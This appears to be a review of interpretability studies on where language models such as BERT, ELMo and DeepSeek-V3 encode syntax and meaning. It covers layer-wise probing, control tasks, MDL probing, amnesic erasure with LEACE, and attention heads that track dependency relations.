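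Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained a separate classifier on each layer of BERT-base, using the vector of a special token that BERT places before every sentence. They used ten tests from Conneau and colleagues, who had grouped them into surface, syntactic and semantic tests. They concluded that surface information is in the bottom layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top.

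| Test | Group | Best layer | Accuracy at best layer | Accuracy at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2% | 69.5% |
| Which word the sentence contains | Surface | 4 | 69.8% | 49.1% |
| Depth of the parse tree | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3% | 34.7% |
| Sequence of main phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1% | 76.5% |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0% | 86.4% |
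| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Number of the subject | Semantic | 6 | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| Number of the object | Semantic | 7 | 82.2% | 78.7% |
| Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | Semantic | 12 | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | Semantic | 9 | 78.7% | 74.9% |

### Objections to the pipeline claim

The surface tests peak early, but the syntactic and semantic tests overlap almost completely. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) measured the rank correlation between each test's best layer and its place in the supposed pipeline. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.596 for all ten tests and 0.269 without the surface tests. With their own probe, run from 20 random starting points, the figures were 0.503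 and 0.134.

The layer with the highest accuracy can also be nearly arbitrary. Accuracy on tense varies by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11, so a tiny change could move the peak from the middle of the network to near the top. Niu and colleagues' own probe selects which layers to weight for each sentence, and the selection varied widely between sentences and between random starting points.

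Three of the five tests labelled "semantic" measure tense or number, and Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that these are arguably syntax or morphology. None of the five covers word similarity, paraphrase or semantic roles. Jawahar and colleagues' results are therefore decent evidence that sentence length and word identity become less readable with depth, but they provide very little evidence about whether meaning comes after grammar.

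Tenney and colleagues did test semantic roles, so their evidence is more relevant. Niu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.93) between their expected layers and the pipeline order. But a task can have a high expected layer even if its information isn't located late in the network. If performance on a task improves equally at layers 1, 2 and 3 and then stops improving, the expected layer is 2. If it improves equally at all 24 layers, the expected layer is 12.5, even though layer 1 contributes as much as any other. In Tenney and colleagues' data, the largest single improvement came in the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight. Niu and colleagues argue that the data are equally consistent with syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through the network, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

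The difficulty of the examples is another possible explanation. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the probes get many examples right early because shallow cues are enough, while harder examples need more layers. Jawahar and colleagues found this effect within a single syntactic property, subject-verb agreement. They hid the verb and trained a classifier to predict whether it was singular or plural from the vector at that position. The table shows how accuracy changed with how many nouns of the opposite grammatical number came between the subject and the verb.

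| Intervening nouns | Layer 1 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 95.7% (layer 8) |
| 1 | 40.4% | 75.7% (layer 8) |
| 2 | 23.2% | 58.7% (layer 8) |
| 4 | 20.0% | 48.9% (layer 9) |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the low scores at layer 1 suggest that the classifier was using the wrong nouns. In easy sentences, layer 1 is nearly as good as any other layer, but a single intervening noun makes the middle layers necessary. A semantic task might therefore have a later expected layer than a syntactic one just because its examples are harder. To tell whether difficulty or the type of information explains the later layer, researchers would need syntactic and semantic tests of equal difficulty, which neither 2019 paper had.

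### What the wider literature reports

The finding that syntax is easiest to read in the middle layers has held up better than the pipeline claim. In their 2026 review, Graichen and colleagues found 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was strongest, and the middle layers were the most common answer. The studies usually describe these layers as the strongest site, not the only one. They may also differ on which layers count as "middle" and which as "upper".

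Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes the review classified, 85% recovered syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues caution that publication bias may have raised this figure, because researchers are more likely to publish a probe that works than one that fails. The evidence is also narrow. BERT and its variants account for 58% of all results in the review, 69% of the articles cover only English, and 91% include it. The review includes work only up to July 2025. It covers only syntax, so it can't show whether meaning becomes readable in later layers than syntax.

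Its comparison of BLiMP scores with probing results raises doubts about what probes measure. On BLiMP, models' median scores are above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for binding and negative polarity items. Probing studies, however, report success at similar rates for all phenomena. If a good probing score meant that a model had mastered a phenomenon, the two kinds of evidence should agree more closely.

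### How much of the score is due to the probe?

One reason for the mismatch could be that a probe is itself a trained model. Given enough labelled text, it can memorise that "keys" is a plural noun and "the" is a determiner. It then only needs to identify the word from the vector to score well, even if the vector contains no information about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, estimated how much a probe can achieve this way. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Keys" might always count as an adverb. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

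$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

They tested several probes on layer 1 of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on real tags, but the large MLP can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. For dependency links, a large MLP probe scored slightly higher on the random task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

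The choice of measure can change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, part-of-speech accuracy was higher at ELMo's layer 1 than at layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that memorising is easier at layer 1 because word identity is easier to read there. ELMo isn't a transformer, but the same problem could affect layer comparisons in any model where word identity becomes harder to read in deeper layers.

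Simpler probes are one remedy. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 greatly increased selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes but didn't reliably help. But simple probes may miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly, which is why Conneau and colleagues, among others, had favoured more complex ones.

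Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. Imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version they call the online code, she sends a small first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions are cheap. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. With $K$ possible labels and $m$ items in the first of $B$ blocks, the total is

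$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} -\log_2 q_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $h_j$ and $y_j$ are the vector and label of item $j$, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe after training on all the blocks before block $b$. If the labels follow a clear pattern in the vectors, the probe learns it from a few examples and the rest of the message is short. Random tags stay expensive for longer, because what the probe learns about one word doesn't help with the next.

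Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a large MLP probe.

| Layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, even though the real tags needed only slightly more than half as many bits. At layer 1, accuracy on the two differed by less than six points, but code length differed more than fivefold. Code length therefore distinguishes real structure from memorisation much better than accuracy does, and it doesn't require choosing the right probe size. It doesn't settle which layer is best for part of speech, because layer 1 has a shorter code and higher accuracy for real tags, but layer 2 has a larger gap between real and random tags. The method is still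 used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task itself. It prompts the model for the label instead of training a classifier on the vectors. This method scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, even though other experiments in the paper had suggested that it learns little by itself. The paper argues that the probe may not be solely responsible for success on random labels. That seems right, because if a vector identifies its word, any label that depends only on the word is in a sense already readable from it.

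### Word identity and inflection in newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, went well beyond BERT and English. They probed 25 models, from BERT-base to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. One probe predicted a word's lexeme, its dictionary entry, so that "walk" and "walked" have the same label. Another predicted its inflection, such as plural or past tense, so that "walked" and "jumped" have the same label. Their linear probe is a ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

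$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y$$

Each row of $X$ is a word's vector, and the matching row of $Y$ has a 1 for that word's correct label and a 0 for every other label. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller. The predicted label for a new vector $x$ is the one with the highest score in $xW$.

Inflection could be read out at every layer. The accuracy of linear probes stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 in English and around 0.8 to 0.9 in Turkish, the hardest of the six languages. Accuracy on lexemes started between 0.8 and 1.0 in English and fell with depth, most steeply in encoder models like BERT. In Turkish, it fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

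Li and Subramani describe lexical identity as becoming increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers. The evidence for this is rather thin, because their MLP probe was only slightly more accurate than the linear one at most depths. If the information were still there in a nonlinear form, the MLP might be expected to have a larger advantage, although with only 64 hidden units it may have been too small to recover it. The decline in accuracy with depth is clearer than its cause. Li and Subramani also point out that there are far more lexemes than inflections and that rare words cause many of the errors, so some of the difference in accuracy between the two tasks may arise because lexemes are harder to predict.

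Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes. The researchers conclude from the near-zero value that high lexeme accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. But the design of the test would be expected to produce a near-zero value anyway. The control task gives each word form a random label, and a word's lexeme also depends almost entirely on its form, so the probe has to memorise in both cases. Inflection is different because one pattern can cover thousands of words. Low selectivity is therefore weak evidence that early layers lack information about lexemes.

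They also compared the residual stream with the outputs of attention heads. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream, while inflection was fairly readable from both. The lexeme gap makes sense if attention mostly brings in information about other words. The residual stream also contains the original token embedding, so the gap doesn't show that the MLP layers supply a word's identity.

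To identify a lexeme, a probe only has to distinguish one word from another, not capture what the word means, and inflection is mostly visible in a single word's form. Neither task requires the links between words that tree distances and semantic roles depend on, so these results don't show that the pipeline runs in reverse, with meaning fading early and grammar lasting to the end. Comparing layers also gives hardly any information about where inflection is located, because a probe that scores above 0.9 at every depth can't show which layers, if any, the model relies on.

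## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A model's later layers may never use the information that a probe finds. Researchers can look for signs of use by comparing many models. If the syntax that probes recover helps a model tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, models should do better on minimal pairs when probes can recover their syntax more accurately.

### Readable trees and minimal pairs in 32 models

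Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, made this comparison with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. They trained three probes on each model to recover dependency trees. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and the second was a variant that can only rotate the vectors and rescale each axis. The third predicted which word each word depends on, so it also had to recover the direction of each link. Before training the probes, they subtracted each word's token embedding from its later vectors to reduce the influence of word meaning.

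They then took each probe from its best layer, applied it to the acceptable sentence of every BLiMP pair, and fitted a straight line across the models:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the share of correct links and $y$ is the model's accuracy on the minimal pairs. Adjusted $R^2$ estimates how much of the variation between models the line explains. It can fall slightly below zero if the line explains nothing.

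| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | Adjusted $R^2$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Rotating and rescaling variant | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| Which word each word depends on | 0.000 | −0.033 | 0.998 |

A 10-point higher tree accuracy on the structural probe was associated with a 1.3-point higher BLiMP score, a small relation that could be due to chance. On subject-verb agreement, which ought to depend on syntax, higher tree accuracy was associated with slightly lower scores.

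Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement (the match between "many girls" and "themselves") had a significant relation to tree accuracy, and only for two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues give a good reason to discount this result. They also trained a control probe to recover similarities between words of the same class from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. Although this probe had nothing to do with syntax, it predicted the models' scores on irregular word forms (adjusted $R^2$ of 0.299) about as well as the structural probe predicted their scores on anaphor agreement (0.268).

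They also looked at single links. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb has to agree with "prints", so the link between these two words should matter most. In three of four difficult test sets, most models either passed the pair when the probe missed the relevant link or failed it when the probe found the link in roughly 40 to 60% of cases. Two unrelated outcomes would disagree half the time if either had a 50% success rate, so this is close to no relation.

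These results are a strong argument against using probe scores to rank models by grammatical ability, but they don't show that models don't use syntax trees. Two models might use the same tree, but a linear probe might recover it more easily from one than from the other. The tree score also averages over all links, while a minimal pair often depends on one. And 32 models from about a dozen families are a small sample for detecting a weak relation.

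The opposite mismatch also occurs, when a model's vectors distinguish acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones more clearly than its probabilities do. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes that separate the two directly did worse overall than comparing the model's probabilities, but better on some BLiMP test sets in nearly every model.

### Removing information instead of parts

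Correlations between models can't show whether any one model uses a property. To test that, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect, but Graichen and colleagues report that only 19% of studies do this.

Ablating an attention head removes everything the head contributes, whatever it is about. Researchers can instead remove one kind of information and leave all the parts in place. They find the directions in the vector space that carry a property, project them out of the vectors, and run the rest of the model on the result. For one direction $w$, a vector $h$ becomes

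$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{|w|^2}\, w$$

If $h$ is (3, 1) and $w$ is (1, 1), then $h \cdot w$ is 4 and $|w|^2$ is 2, so the formula subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). The new vector is at a right angle to $w$. The same is true of every other vector after this step, so a probe that reads only along $w$ now gives the same answer for every word. To remove several independent directions at once, researchers stack them as the rows of a matrix $W$ and compute

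$$h' = \left(I - W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}W\right)h$$

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to BERT-base. They repeatedly trained a linear classifier for a property and projected out the directions it used, a method similar to the one Lasri and colleagues later used for grammatical number. The process stopped when a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word from its altered final-layer vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

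| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
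| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The unaltered model predicted about 94% of words correctly. Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which scores 59%, but removing this information did not make the model worse at predicting words. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only 0.085. However, six properties are too few to estimate a correlation, and their probe accuracies aren't comparable, because always guessing the most common label scores 86% for names but 11% for dependency labels. The phrase boundary result is more convincing evidence that a probe can read a property the model doesn't use.

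In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which made the task easy. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57%. Removing the 12 word classes lowered it to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Removing phrase boundaries lowered it by less than two points, though the effect was larger in the middle layers. The layers where a property mattered most were often not those where a probe could read it most easily.

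The hidden-word experiment also showed what BERT uses word class for.

| Hidden word | Accuracy before | Accuracy without word class |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.0% | 4.3% |
| Determiner | 82.3% | 16.6% |
| Verb | 46.7% | 35.0% |
| Noun | 42.9% | 34.3% |

Without information about word class, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. English has only a few determiners and conjunctions, so knowing that one belongs in the gap almost determines the answer, while knowing that a noun belongs there still leaves thousands of options.

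### How much of the damage comes from the method?

Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of a vector, whatever those directions encode. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) therefore repeats three of the tests with two methods that change the vectors less. For each label, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average of all other vectors to the average of the vectors with that label. LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess.

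The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each method, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
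| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the drop in performance wasn't evidence that BERT used either property. The gentler methods remove only 12 to 45 directions. Removing that many random directions does almost no harm, but removing the targeted ones still lowers performance. BERT seems to use dependency labels when it predicts words, but removing them lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, far less than the 87 points the 2020 figures suggested.

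*LEACE* (2023), which introduced the erasure method of the same name, found much the same in decoder-only models. Erasing part of speech made all the tested models much worse at predicting text, whereas erasing a random subspace had little or no effect. An older method did more damage, so using it would have overstated how much the models rely on part of speech.

All these methods remove only what a linear classifier can find, so a model might still use the property in a nonlinear form. They also remove anything that happens to correlate with the property. To check for this, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output step. Accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% for dependency labels after the original method, which had evidently destroyed other information too.

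In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese, then used LEACE to erase syntax from every layer. Phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects in the training sentences, but modified indirect objects in the test sentences, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The full model translated 47% of the test sentences correctly, but a subset of its weights translated 91% correctly when the researchers switched off the rest.

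Erasing all information about phrase boundaries reduced this subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero, so here the model did need that information. Erasing only the boundaries of phrases that modify indirect objects reduced accuracy much less, although a model following the grammatical rule should have needed exactly those boundaries. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork partly relied on a shortcut. To check whether word meaning survived, they used a linear probe on the full model's encoder to translate the content words one by one. It succeeded in 88.8% of sentences after phrase boundaries were erased, compared with 90.1% before.

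Erasure can also miss how a model uses a property. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. In the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth (the number of open brackets) correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but erasing this information from the residual stream did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 points. Further interventions on the queries and keys suggested that the attention head does use nesting depth to determine which position to attend to.

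The gap between reading and using isn't specific to grammar either, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found for truthfulness in Google's Gemma 2.

### Separating syntax from meaning in DeepSeek-V3

None of these experiments removed syntax and meaning from the same vectors in the same way. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, did this with DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. They started with about 2,000 English sentences of 6 to 10 words, most of which had two partners:

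- A syntax twin has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" goes with "A clever fox hid behind a bush".
- A paraphrase has roughly the same meaning but a different structure. "We must carefully observe the rules" goes with "The rules must be followed with care".

The sentences followed 96 part-of-speech templates. For each sentence, the researchers computed a syntax centroid, $S$, by averaging the vectors of other sentences with the same template. These sentences differ in meaning, so the average should mostly keep what the template contributes. For meaning, the researchers computed a semantic centroid, $T$, by averaging the vectors of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. The semantic centroid leaves out both the sentence itself and its paraphrase.

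They then applied the projection formula to the sentence vector $X$:

$$X \perp S = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\, S$$

Removing meaning works the same way with $T$. Each sentence loses only the part of its vector that points towards its own centroid, whereas amnesic probing removes the same directions from every vector.

The researchers represented each sentence as one vector by either joining the vectors of its last few tokens end to end or averaging them. Joining keeps information about word order that averaging loses.

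Their measure of similarity compares neighbourhoods. Suppose that sentence 80 is the nearest neighbour of sentence 5 among the originals. The measure looks at whether the partner of sentence 80 is also close to the partner of sentence 5. With $N$ sentences, let $r^A_{ij}$ be the rank of sentence $j$ when the originals are sorted by distance from sentence $i$, and let $r^B_{ij}$ be the same for their partners. Then

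$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\, r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{i,j:\, r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

The result is close to 1 if nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two sets of distances are unrelated.

| Pairs | Nothing removed | Syntax removed | Meaning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax twins (joined vectors) | Above 0.7 in every layer | Large drop | Little change |
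| Paraphrases (averaged vectors) | Low in early layers, high in the middle, lower again at the last layer | Clear drop, mainly in the middle | Larger drop, mainly in the middle |

Syntax is thus detectable throughout the network, while meaning is concentrated in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues see this as partial support for the idea that models process syntax before meaning. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, showed broadly the same pattern, but in Gemma the similarity of paraphrases peaked much earlier and then fell to a minimum.

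As a control, the researchers removed the centroid of an unrelated sentence or template. This usually did less damage than removing the right one. The most important exception was syntax twins in the middle layers, where removing the wrong template's centroid also had a strong effect when the vectors were joined. The researchers don't explain this effect. It weakens the evidence that the method removes specifically syntactic information in those layers.

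They also tested how the removals affect two probes. The syntax probe was a linear classifier that predicted which of the 96 templates a sentence followed. The meaning probe compared the sentence's vector with those of all the paraphrases and succeeded if the right one was among the three closest. Each figure is the share of successes at the best layer, and the syntax probe's figure comes first.

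| What was removed | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.55 |
| Syntax | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.01 / 0.92 | 0.01 / 0.64 |
| Meaning | 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.42 |
| Another template's syntax | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.54 |
| Another sentence's meaning | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.53 |

Removing syntax nearly disables the syntax probe without harming the meaning probe, and removing meaning does the reverse. All three models show this double dissociation, and the random controls have only small effects.

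The fall from 0.85 to 0.10 doesn't show that all the syntax was removed, though, because the classifier was likely to fail even if the vectors still contained other traces of the template. The researchers trained it on the unaltered syntax twins and tested it on the altered originals. The direction they removed from each sentence was the average of the twins with its template, which is close to what a linear classifier would learn to use. Elazar and colleagues kept training new classifiers until none could detect the property, and a similar check here would show how much syntax is gone. The removal of meaning was incomplete, since DeepSeek's altered vectors still led to the right paraphrase 66% of the time.

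### Why removing syntax both hurts and helps

In the neighbourhood comparison, removing meaning left syntactic similarity almost unchanged, but removing syntax made paraphrases less similar. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that syntax includes information that meaning depends on, such as a noun's position relative to the verb. They describe the asymmetry as compatible with the view in linguistics that syntax is an autonomous module.

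The meaning probe's results don't fit this explanation well. After syntax was removed, success at finding the right paraphrase rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in DeepSeek, and it rose in the other two models as well. If removing syntax had destroyed part of the meaning, success should have fallen. These are single runs, and the best layer may differ from row to row, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

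The two measures may disagree because they depend on different properties of the vectors. The probe is used to find one paraphrase, which by design has a different structure from the original. The original's syntax only hinders this search, so removing it should help. The neighbourhood measure depends on how all the sentences are arranged relative to each other. Two originals with the same template may also have paraphrases with similar structures, for instance because both changed from active to passive. Some of the "semantic" similarity would then be syntactic, and would disappear when the syntax centroid is removed. Nobody has tested this explanation, so for now the asymmetry is weak evidence that meaning depends on syntax in these models.

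The centroids are also only rough stand-ins for syntax and meaning. "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same template as "I liked the twist in the plot", but "with a spoon" belongs with the verb and "in the plot" with the noun. The researchers checked samples and found that most templates had a single structure. Even so, a probe can identify a template by recovering the sequence of word classes, without the links between words. The semantic centroid has a similar problem, because translations of a sentence share its topic and most of its word meanings as well as who did what to whom. A match between paraphrases could depend largely on individual words, and the researchers allowed a sentence and its paraphrase to share up to 65% of their words.

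Together, the two centroids account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors, even in the middle layers. The rest may contain aspects of syntax and meaning that simple averages miss, or other kinds of information. No sentence had more than ten words, so the results may not hold for long sentences with several clauses, where syntax is hardest to track.

The most important limit for the question of use is that Acevedo and colleagues measured distances and probe scores but never had the model continue from the altered vectors. The experiment shows that syntax and meaning are partly separable in what researchers can read from DeepSeek-V3. It can't show whether the model would start making grammatical errors without its syntax centroids, or lose track of its topic without the semantic ones.

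## Do particular attention heads carry syntax?

Only attention heads move information between words, so any information about the subject in a verb's vector must have come through them. Researchers can examine heads one at a time without training a probe, because each head's attention weights link words to other words, much as a parse tree does.

### Scoring a head against a parse tree

Linguists usually call the word that another word depends on its head, but "governor" avoids confusion with attention heads. To score an attention head, researchers find the word that each word attends to most and check whether it is the governor. For one type of grammatical link, $l$, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, write the accuracy as

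$$\text{accuracy}_l = \frac{\left|\{(i,j) \in E_l : j = \arg\max_k A_{ik}\}\right|}{|E_l|}$$

Here $E_l$ contains every pair of a dependent $i$ and its governor $j$ joined by that type of link, and $A_{ik}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $k$. Researchers also run the test in the other direction, because some heads attend from governors to dependents.

Governors are often close to their dependents, so a head could score well just by attending to the next word. The usual baseline is therefore the best fixed offset, a rule such as "the governor is always one word to the right". Suppose a head in an encoder like BERT processes "The boy holds the old keys", whose root is "holds".

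| Word | Governor | Next word | Most attended word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | boy | boy (right) | boy (right) |
| boy | holds | holds (right) | The (wrong) |
| the | keys | old (wrong) | keys (right) |
| old | keys | keys (right) | keys (right) |
| keys | holds | none (wrong) | old (wrong) |

Over the whole sentence, the head and the offset rule each identify three of the five governors correctly. But on the two instances of "the", the head is right both times and the offset rule only once. A head can therefore be good at one kind of link and still show no advantage over the offset rule when scored on entire trees.

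### Heads that track one relation

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) scored all 144 attention heads of BERT-base on how well they found each word's governor, the word it grammatically depends on, in sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The best head found only 34.5% of governors, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Some heads did far better on individual grammatical relations.

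| Relation (dependent in italics) | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner: "*the* keys" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object: "holds the *keys*" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary: "*was* held" | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Object of a preposition: "on the *chair*" | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun: "*door* key" | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Preposition: "sat *on*" | 66.7% | 61.8% |
| Subject: "the *boy* holds" | 58.5% | 45.5% |

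Choosing the best of 144 heads gives attention a slight advantage, but too small a one to explain its 47-point lead on direct objects. The results are much weaker for subjects, which matter most for agreement. For prepositions and noun modifiers, the best head may do little more than attend to a neighbouring word.

Heads that track a relation must also attend to something when the relation is absent. In head 10 of BERT's layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to a special token that separates texts. This token receives over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Clark and colleagues estimated that changing how much attention it gets would barely affect BERT's output, and suggested that attending to it lets a head do nothing.

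Another head links expressions that refer to the same person or thing, which is closer to meaning than to syntax. It picked out an earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that looks for the nearest mention with the same main word.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found similar heads in models that translate from English. They examined the 48 heads of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence, and classed a head as syntactic if it beat the best offset by at least 10% on one of four relations. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head found a verb's subject 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the best offset. In a model trained on a standard translation dataset, the figures were 45% and 35%. The researchers suggest that the difference is due to the variety of subjects, since about 53%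 were first or second person in the subtitles, compared with 9% in the other dataset. The subtitle model may therefore have needed to check the subject more often to choose the right Russian verb form.

The number of heads that count as syntactic depends heavily on the definition. Limisiewicz and Mareček list shares of 15–19% for Voita and colleagues' models, 0–8% for a study that required one head to produce a whole tree, and 46% for a study of BERT. These figures can't be compared as measures of how much syntax the models' attention contains.

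English word order is fairly rigid, so it is hard to tell whether a head tracks a syntactic relation or just a fixed distance between words. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, therefore tested multilingual BERT on 18 languages. One head in layer 3 recovered 60% of the links between subjects and verbs in English and 52% in Hindi, where the object often comes between the two. Always choosing the word at the best fixed distance recovered 39% in English but only 10% in Hindi. Since no single distance works well in Hindi, this head must be using more than position.

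### How many heads can a model lose?

Finding that a head follows a grammatical relation doesn't show that the model needs it. Voita and colleagues tested this by pruning, which means removing heads for good. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and continued training the encoder with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

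A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. On the standard dataset, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15 points, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The subtitle model's score fell by 0.25 points when only 4 heads remained.

Pruning removed the heads with a recognisable function last. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for every function that the researchers had identified. With fewer heads, some that had tracked neighbouring words started tracking syntactic links as well. The surviving heads could take on new functions because the encoder kept training. The experiment therefore shows how few heads the model needs for translation after it adjusts, but not how much the removed heads had contributed before.

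Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. In an English–French translation model with 96 encoder heads, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference in only 8 cases, and half of those removals improved the translations. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could reduce any one layer to a single head without a significant loss in performance.

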